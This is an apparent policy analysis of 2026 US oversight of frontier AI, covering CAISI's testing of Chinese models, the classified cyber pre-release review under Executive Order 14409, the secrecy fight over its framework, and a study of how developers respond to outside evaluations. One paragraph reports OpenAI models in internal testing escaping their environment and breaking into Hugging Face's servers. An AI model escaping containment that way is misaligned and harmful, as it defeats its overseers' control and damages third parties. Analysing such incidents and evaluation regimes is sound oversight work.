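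But a finding that is useful to trade officials can still be correct, and American businesses have good reason to want an independent assessment. The committee took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models, and warned that companies can adapt and rename such a model without disclosing its origin. Chinese developers' own test results do not meet this need. Z.ai, for example, published none for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

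Outsiders can also check much of the work. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same parameters, apply the published settings and repeat the public benchmarks. DeepSeek or Z.ai could do this and publish any errors they found. The hijacking tests and PortBench are harder to check because CAISI keeps them private.

CAISI has published results favorable to the Chinese models it tested, which is the best evidence against deliberate bias. It found V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival and GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to hijacking. Bias seems a greater danger in the choice of questions and the wording of summaries than in the scores.

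The V4 Pro evaluation is the best designed of the three. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, published its method in detail and reported an inconvenient result on cost. The main weakness is that the eight-month figure depends heavily on three tests. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation was the broadest and found a serious problem with hijacking, but its cost finding was soon out of date, and Lutnick claimed more than its scores supported.

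The Kimi K3 assessment is too narrow to support a general ranking, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. It is still good rapid testing, because defenders had the results, with their limits clearly stated, four days before anyone could download the model. Its reassuring comparison with American models soon became outdated. In September, according to the House committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

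## The classified pre-release review created in June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to give the government early access to American models with hacking abilities of this kind. Security agencies measure a model's abilities with a classified test. If those abilities exceed a secret threshold, the developer can let the government examine the model before other organisations receive it. The order does not name CAISI and leaves the centre's testing agreements in place, so a developer may now deal with two groups of government testers.

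### How the order was made

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April prompted the order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from a left-leaning think tank. For some weeks people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", which would approve models before release much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order as ruling out that idea.

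Shortly after CAISI announced its new agreements in May, it was told to take the announcement down while the White House drafted the order, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House may have wanted to settle its own review before the Commerce Department advertised a different one, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence for this.

The White House cancelled a signing planned for 21 May, and Trump signed the order twelve days later. During drafting, officials reportedly cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30. The difference matters to a company that releases models often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. A 90-day period would have required OpenAI to hand over the second model by 19 August, before it had released the first. OpenAI would probably have had to delay the launch or submit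 an unfinished model.

The British cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, so thirty days is enough for a similar test, but only if the testers have built it in advance. How useful the period is therefore depends on how much the agencies have prepared before a model arrives.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. According to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the agencies met the deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft.

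The agencies first had to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities" and keep it up to date. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and avoids revealing which attacks worry the government most.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model reaches the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The threshold is based on measured ability, which is a better guide to danger than the computing power that triggered Biden's 2023 reporting duty, since a small model can be good at hacking and a huge one can be harmless. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether its next model will count, especially when the threshold is secret. The order partly solves this by letting developers ask the government about models still under development.

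The framework that officials showed companies on 4 August apparently adds further conditions. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those last two terms. This doesn't quite match the order, which uses a fixed threshold of hacking ability, because what counts as state of the art changes as models improve. A model released in 2028 that hacks exactly as well as GPT-6.2 Astra does now could be above the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework, because better models would exist by then. That might be sensible, as attackers would probably already have something equally good, but the agencies would need to choose which rule they are applying.

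The exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds, because a review before release matters more when the developer cannot recall the model. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A defender of the exemption could answer that Chinese developers would ignore an American review, so it would burden only their American competitors.

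The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Axios reported that the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

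Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. This lets testers examine the version people will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems found.

Finally, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. Under the order, the purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals have an equally capable tool. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reported flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The order does not provide a way to settle disagreements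 over who should be a partner, but since the framework is voluntary, the developer presumably has the final say, at least formally.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that such a requirement would have needed a statute anyway. The clause governs only how officials and judges read section 3, and does not prevent the government from restricting a model under another law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

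NYU Stern's centre pointed out that the section's clause rules out a mandatory system, but the benchmark would provide the measurement such a system needs. If Congress later required approval for dangerous models, it could tie the requirement to a threshold the NSA already uses.

### When the 30 days begin

The 30-day period comes before the model goes to trusted partners. *AI+ Government* mistakenly placed it before public release, a difference that affects who sees the model first.

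If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, government access can begin under the order on 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on 2 March, a day after the partners had received the model, and the government could hardly use its findings to help choose them. Under the actual rule, 61 days pass between the start of government access and the public launch. The developer chooses the 31 days between the two releases, because the order does not specify how long partners should have the model before the public gets it, or whether a public release must follow.

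In practice, the government has intervened in the period that the order leaves open. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to a company statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The wait of about twelve days came after partners had the model, and section 3 does not provide for it.

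GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was ready, so it is better evidence of what officials wanted than of how the finished review works. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI released the model in phases in September. A phased release would be expected if OpenAI had followed the order, but it does not by itself show that a review took place, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, before the order existed.

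The dates for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a review is likely to start before a model's safeguards are final. A full 30-day review before the launch on 17 November would have started by 18 October, or earlier if partners received the model first. OpenAI was still supplying testers with corrected versions on 6 November, so government testers who started on time would have examined a model whose safeguards later changed. This matters less for tests of raw hacking ability, which evaluators usually run with the safeguards off.

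In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.) OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra to the UK AI Security Institute a week before launch. OpenAI's safety report on the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also has sections on the institute's tests. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably reach any useful cyber threshold, because it broke into the institute's hardest network on every attempt. So either the framework allows some sharing with allies or OpenAI did not feel bound by it.

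### Who leads and who is only consulted

Three departments lead the work under section 3 and must produce the benchmark and the framework: the Treasury, Defense (through the Director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through the head of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST), but they can disregard the comments they receive.

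For the threshold determination, the order requires the Director of the NSA to consult a shorter list of officials: the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from Defense. The list omits Commerce and the Treasury, even though the Treasury is one of the three leaders.

The Treasury is a surprising choice to lead a test of hacking ability, but it probably has the role because banks are attractive targets and because it runs the clearinghouse. The NSA is a more obvious choice, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had already given it classified tests of cyber threats. The memorandum also had the institute at NIST lead the unclassified tests, but the 2026 order does not repeat that provision.

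*AI+ Government* reported that the order gives CAISI no role. The order does not assign it one by name, but NIST's director can ask CAISI's staff for help before commenting on a draft, and they probably know more about testing unreleased models than anyone at the Treasury. Still, an invitation to comment gives NIST a much smaller role than the right to run the tests would.

### Two channels for developers

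CAISI has kept its formal duties since the order. NIST still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among them, and cybersecurity among the risks to evaluate. A company with a very capable new model can therefore take it to CAISI or to the classified review.

| | Agreement with CAISI | Review under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | CAISI, within NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
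| Subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and others | Cyber capability |
| Models | Any that the developer shares | Those above the NSA's threshold, reportedly closed models only |
| Timing | Before and after release, with no published period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Classification | Mostly unclassified, with some support for classified tests | Classified benchmark |
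| Use of the results | Advice to the developer and information for government | Deciding which models are covered |

CAISI's testing and the classified review overlap only on hacking. CAISI remains responsible for testing biological and chemical weapons risks, the strength of safeguards, Chinese models, and any American model below the threshold, which is a lot of work for a unit of its size. But hacking was the risk that prompted the White House to act, and CAISI now shares that testing with agencies that have far more money and the backing of a presidential order.

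Companies may use different channels. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the August meeting and also have agreements with CAISI. Nvidia has not announced such an agreement, but its staff took part in the August discussions, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to deal only with CAISI.

Officials could fairly easily combine the new review with CAISI's testing. The NSA and CISA already belong to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, so a developer could deliver one copy of a model to one secure site for all the agencies to test. Axios reported that various officials, rather than a single office, will conduct the new review, so CAISI's staff could take part.

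Delivering the same model twice would probably be only a nuisance to a large developer, but conflicting conclusions could cause more trouble. CAISI might be satisfied with a repaired safeguard on the public version, while the NSA might still treat the model as covered because of what it can do without safeguards. Both would be right, because they are assessing different things, and the company would have to decide whether to launch. No published document explains which conclusion should prevail, or whether a company that has shared a model with CAISI has also agreed to let the NSA use it.

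### CAISI's directors and the Clayton task force

CAISI had no settled leadership while officials drafted and set up the review. Collin Burns was director for less than a week in April, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) first reported Chris Fall's unexplained departure on 20 July, twelve days before the framework was due.

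NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was still also acting head of CAISI on 8 November, according to ABC News. One advantage of this arrangement is that the order requires the lead agencies to consult Commerce through Raman, so CAISI's acting head now speaks for the department directly. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting director is usually in a weak position to argue with the NSA.

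The turnover may not explain CAISI's small role in the order, although the centre changed directors just as the drafting began. The White House was responding to a model that could hack unusually well, and it might have turned to the NSA even if CAISI had had an experienced director throughout.

In October Trump added another body, an AI task force that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force. He named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

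The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and is also supposed to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. Its report should be ready around February 2027, depending on when the 120 days started. Meanwhile, the task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

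Incident reports would complement pre-release tests. The British test in July showed that a model can cause problems its testers had not planned for, and a benchmark of known attacks would probably miss many of them. But nobody has announced that the task force will take over the review, change the threshold or run its own tests. Its first job may be to settle disputes within the government. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If it succeeds, an obvious next step would be to clarify how CAISI and the NSA divide their work.

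Clayton's appointment also shifts influence further towards the intelligence agencies. The NSA reports to the defence secretary, but it is also part of the intelligence community that Clayton oversees. Commerce leads neither the review nor the task force.

### Should the NSA judge by its own standard?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake, so companies and the public have to trust the result.

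The order's wording is less clear than this objection assumes. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, a phrase that most naturally refers to the threshold. For individual models, the order provides only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether their models are covered. The NSA will probably make those decisions too, since it has the benchmark and the staff, and if it does, the objection is sound.

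Judging a model against a threshold also involves discretion. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach five about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. Testers have to decide whether to run more attempts, change the prompts or accept the first result. An agency that could make those choices without outside scrutiny might reach the answer it preferred without breaking a rule.

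The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the model of FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors examine the security of cloud services before agencies authorise them.

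These laboratories would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA. The Defense Department pays for much of their work, and the NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do make it easier to start quickly. But a laboratory may hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is wrong. Including at least one assessor with a different sponsor, such as a Department of Energy laboratory, would help.

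The proposal would also take time, as the federation acknowledges. An assessor who needed ten days with each model would use a third of the 30-day period. Assessors would cause less delay if they checked the benchmark between releases, when no company is waiting. They could look for faulty tasks, repeat old tests and examine how the NSA had handled borderline results. The setup error in the British institute's hardest network shows why these checks are worth doing. Outsiders could allow for that error because the institute published it, but they would never hear of a similar error in a classified benchmark.

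There is a good case for keeping the testing itself in the NSA. Its staff know of software flaws and methods of attack that are not public, so they can tell whether what a model has found is new. They also know what foreign governments can already do without the model, so they can judge how much difference it would make. Every additional organisation with access to the benchmark makes a leak more likely, and a leaked test is much less useful. A single official responsible for the decision can also reach it faster than a committee, which is important when a company has set a launch date.

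However, the NSA might want to keep a newly discovered flaw for its own operations against foreign networks, while the developer or the software's owner would want it fixed. The order does call for limits on how the government may use the models it receives. None of the public summaries of CAISI's agreements mention such limits. How much protection the order's limits give depends on terms that the White House has not released.

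The NSA seems the right agency to run a classified test of hacking ability, but a poor choice as the only judge of the test's quality. Periodic outside checks would solve most of this problem and cost little. They would not address the conflict of interest over newly found flaws, which needs a rule on disclosure.

The order contains no criteria for the trusted partners. The federation's other proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish qualifications based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it was eligible and what it had to do to qualify. Writing such criteria is ordinary work for a standards body and requires no secret information. It would also give NIST a definite task in a process where its director can now only comment.

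## Who sees the results and whether developers act on them

The developer usually learns of a problem before anyone outside the testing team. For instance, CAISI immediately reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI. Only the developer of a closed model can retrain it or change its filters. CAISI can also pass findings to national security agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Developers may not see the results of the classified review. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, noted in a letter to White House officials that Executive Order 14409 lets the Director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore give the government access to a model for 30 days and learn little more than that the model is covered. The NSA would have good reason to withhold an assessment that revealed a secret method of attack, but doing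 so could leave the developer unaware of a weakness it needs to fix.

The public sees test findings last, if at all. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two ways that findings were published from a group of outside testers that included CAISI and the British institute. Either the company summarised the evaluator's main findings itself, or the evaluator published them after the company had reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it. Some agreements also include an exit clause, which lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that readers then learn only that a review took place. Nobody has disclosed whether CAISI's memoranda contain such a clause.

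### The pause in CAISI's publications

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

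A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Journal's sources also described a disagreement within the administration, with some officials believing the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may therefore have resulted as much from a dispute over who runs the testing as from concern about what attackers might read.

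Some assessments still came out. CAISI and the British institute published theirs of Kimi K3 on 23 July, before the agencies' deadline for putting the review in place. CAISI also published one of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after the Journal's report. Both models are Chinese. Officials may have meant the pause to cover only American models, or they may have made an exception because the AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to publish its work on Chinese models where appropriate. They may also have quietly lifted the pause.

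Security concerns alone might favor withholding results on Chinese models rather than American ones. An attacker who reads that Kimi K3 is good at hacking can download it and use it indefinitely, whereas the developer of a closed American model can tighten its filters or close the attacker's account. The better argument for publishing results only on Chinese models is that American businesses have few other sources of warning about them, while an American developer can fix a problem privately after CAISI reports it.

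The pause probably deprived the public of less information than news coverage implied, because CAISI had apparently published no full assessment of an American model in the previous year. Partners have also published some of its work since then, such as Scale AI's chemistry test of about 30 frontier models. But CAISI could have changed its own publishing practice at any time, and it would find a White House instruction much harder to ignore.

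Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter. Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He also accepted the administration's security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise. His examples of useful publications were all about Chinese models, including the DeepSeek evaluation, with its warning to businesses about security flaws. The government could therefore satisfy much of the letter without publishing anything about an American model, and as far as the public can tell, it has done roughly that.

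### The withheld framework and the lawsuit

The government has not published the rules of the new review either. When officials announced in August that they had finished the voluntary framework, they said the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). One official told reporters that the framework being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

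Companies were able to see the AI model evaluation framework. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended a meeting about it on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News.

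Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, with certain exemptions. On 1 September the group sued four agencies that had not produced any records. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the terms and names of the participants, the criteria for giving organisations access to models, and the legal basis for the programme. It explicitly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the request.

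The group argues less carefully in public. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes on its behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This overstates the law, because the order makes the review voluntary. The claim is closer to what happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models.

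In mid-September, the White House science office released the first documents, 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. The administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

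Cairncross's office refused in a letter of 30 October, on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site, summarises the letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The office found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
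|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers material that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and exemption 5 covers privileged communications within government.

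The use of exemption 1 is surprising because it covers only properly classified information, and in August an official had called the framework unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow under certain conditions. Or only some passages may be classified, in which case the agency would normally have to release the rest, but the office said it could not reasonably separate any part.

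Exemption 5 is also open to challenge. It protects advice given before a decision more readily than finished rules, and officials had already shown this document to outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, argued in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the agencies concerned have no executive privilege. But Cairncross's office also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover a final document, so a judge's decision is hard to predict. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

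The earliest message in the index that names trusted partners is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted by companies. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government decides which ones to clear, which would give officials more influence than the order's wording implies. The messages continue until 17 September, two weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases. The descriptions in the index don't identify any company or model, but they are the best public evidence so far that the government was still clearing partners after the framework was finished.

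The office listed only one record on the framework's legal authority, the draft order of May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. Officials need no special power to accept a voluntary offer, so the lack of a later legal opinion would matter much only if a company felt unable to refuse the review.

### Secrecy, publication and the options between them

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it, at least until the developer fixes the problem. Criminals can use even a bare score to decide which model is worth stealing or misusing. If the NSA announced that a model had found a flaw the agency already knew about, it would reveal what its own hackers knew. Tests of unreleased models also involve trade secrets, such as a model's abilities and launch date,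 and developers might share less if they expected the government to publish their failures.

Most of these reasons weaken with time. In ordinary software security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately, give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it, and then publish. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in September 2025 when they described the problems government testers had found and the repairs that followed.

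Researchers need published methods and results to find mistakes and build on earlier work. Buyers need them to choose between models. A hospital, for example, would like to know which of two models an attacker can hijack more easily, but it can hardly run the test itself. Protect Democracy added that companies excluded from early access cannot find out why, and that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government already tests for a problem they are working on.

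The group's example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, independent evaluators invited by OpenAI to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. The public therefore had both accounts within about six weeks. Detailed publication is thus possible even after a serious security failure, although the investigation needed OpenAI's consent and the company could hardly have kept the incident quiet.

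The arguments for keeping the framework secret are weak. An attacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for review or how long the government keeps a model. According to The Daily Signal, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. But agencies routinely publish rules that are still changing and revise them later. In the same article, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

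This view has unusually wide support. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has 28 signatories, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions. They also warned that rules known only to the largest AI companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The government could meet most of this request by publishing the seven pages with the sensitive lines removed.

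Test results need a finer division. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes one for private evaluators, and CAISI could adapt it:

- The company and the body that oversees the evaluator receive the full report, including confidential material.
- A business that uses the model receives the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets.
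- Lessons from many evaluations, such as common failures, circulate anonymously.
- The public receives a statement in a fixed format, covering the scope of the evaluation, the overall result and its limitations.

The fixed format is the most useful part of the proposal. If every statement has to include a result and its limitations, a developer cannot easily negotiate to have unfavorable findings left out of the summary. Without such a rule, developers and evaluators may argue over what the summary should include and delay publication, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns.

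Developers have accepted more openness than a short standard statement from NIST would require. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit organisation, non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not always tell where something was missing. Three of the four companies also have agreements with CAISI, and it would be odd if they objected to the NIST statement after accepting METR's terms. The British institute already publishes success rates, costs and its own set-up errors within weeks of a model's release.

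### The Belfer Center study

Publication also affects whether anyone can check that developers respond. On 18 November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues counted developers' public responses. They collected reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and narrowed down the findings in steps.

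| Step | Number | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Evaluations published from March 2023 to August 2026 |
| Findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Measured results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | Findings that met criteria defined in advance |
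| No adequate public response | 154 | Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard. This was sensible, because a company cannot easily dismiss a finding as irrelevant when its own policy describes that kind of risk. It also reduced the number of findings from 1,120 to 211, because many evaluations report that a model did well or measure something that nobody considers dangerous.

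A response counted as adequate only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk, which is partly a matter of judgement. Companies gave an adequate public response to 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings (14%).

Governments also seldom acted on the results. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. Congressional reports that cite evaluations, such as the House Homeland Security Committee's report citing NIST's judgement of a Z.ai model, are useful to lawmakers but do not require developers to change anything.

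The headline figures combine all three kinds of evaluator, so they do not show whether companies respond more often to governments than to universities. There is reason to expect that they do, because a government tester with a testing agreement often reports before release, when repairs are easiest, and talks directly to the engineers who can make them. An academic may publish a finding about a model that the company is about to replace. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific repairs and credited the government testers, which would probably count as adequate responses. But the companies chose which cases to describe, so these two favourable examples cannot be used to estimate how often companies respond.

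### Why silence does not prove inaction

The 86% figure measures missing public evidence. Suppose companies really fix a share *f* of the significant problems, and publicly document and attribute a share *d* of those fixes. The study observed only the product:

*f* × *d* = 25 ÷ 179 ≈ 0.14.

The share of problems with documented fixes is a minimum for the share companies actually fixed, assuming the documented fixes are real, but we can infer little about the maximum from it. If companies document half of their fixes, they fixed about 28% of the problems. If they document one fix in five, they fixed about 70%. They could even have fixed every problem and left about six in seven fixes undocumented.

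The researchers counted a response only if the company documented it, so a real repair could count as no response. For example, SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to correct the model before launch. This happened too late to be included in the study, but if OpenAI had made the same repair a year earlier and never described it, the researchers would have counted the finding among the 154 without a response.

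Companies have several reasons to say nothing about fixes. Describing a fix may help attackers work out the original flaw, and lawyers may worry that it will read as an admission of fault. A company may also have fixed the problem as part of a larger update and see no reason to credit one evaluator. It may not have finished acting on the most recent findings, since the study appeared less than four months after the first reports of August 2026.

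Confidentiality is a weak excuse for developers' silence about the findings in this study, since all of them came from published reports. A company reveals little by announcing that it has fixed a flaw the public can already read about, and it would normally welcome the good publicity. Its silence is therefore some evidence, though not proof, that it has not acted. The study makes a good case that developers rarely report what they do with outside findings.

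A lack of published findings is much less informative for government tests done under confidential agreements. Most of CAISI's 40 or so evaluations never became public reports, so the count could not include their findings. If each evaluation had produced two serious findings, about 80 would be missing, nearly half as many as the 179 that the researchers examined. Developers may have fixed almost all of these problems before release, or they may have released models with known problems, and confidentiality would keep the public from knowing which.

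Outsiders could repeat the original tests on each developer's current models to partly check whether developers have acted on the results. Retesting a sample of 50 of the 154 findings would give a rough idea of how many problems remain. It would not show whether a company acted because of the evaluator's report, and it could not cover unpublished findings.

CAISI would have to keep a register for those. Each entry would need the date of the finding, the exact version of the model, the severity, the developer's response, the result of a second test, and whether the company released the model before or after the fix. Without the second test, the register would record only what developers claimed about the fix. The yearly report to the president under Biden's 2024 memorandum would have come close to this, but it is no longer required.

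Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. A particularly relevant example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation crashes and, like CAISI, has no power to regulate. Its safety recommendations are not binding, but it publishes them, and the Department of Transportation must by law answer those addressed to it within 90 days. The board then publicly records whether it finds the answer acceptable.

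CAISI could not copy this for an unrepaired flaw in an unreleased model, but it could publish yearly totals. For instance, it could say that it reported 30 serious problems, of which developers fixed 22 before release and 5 afterwards, while 3 remain. With only five developers under agreement, even totals might sometimes identify a company, so CAISI would have to combine several years or leave out some details. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and has staff with security clearances, could check the totals against the confidential register.

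## Why companies sign: pressure, incentives and proposed laws

The testing agreements are voluntary, but by June 2026 every large American developer except Meta had signed one. Companies get some benefits from signing. The government also buys from these companies and can restrict what they sell, so refusing its requests may feel risky.

### What a developer gains and risks

Signing lets a developer benefit from classified expertise that it can hardly get elsewhere. It can hire chemists and hackers, but they cannot legally tell it whether a model's answer matches secret weapons data. Government testing also gives developers early warning of flaws, as it did for OpenAI when CAISI tested attacks on ChatGPT Agent.

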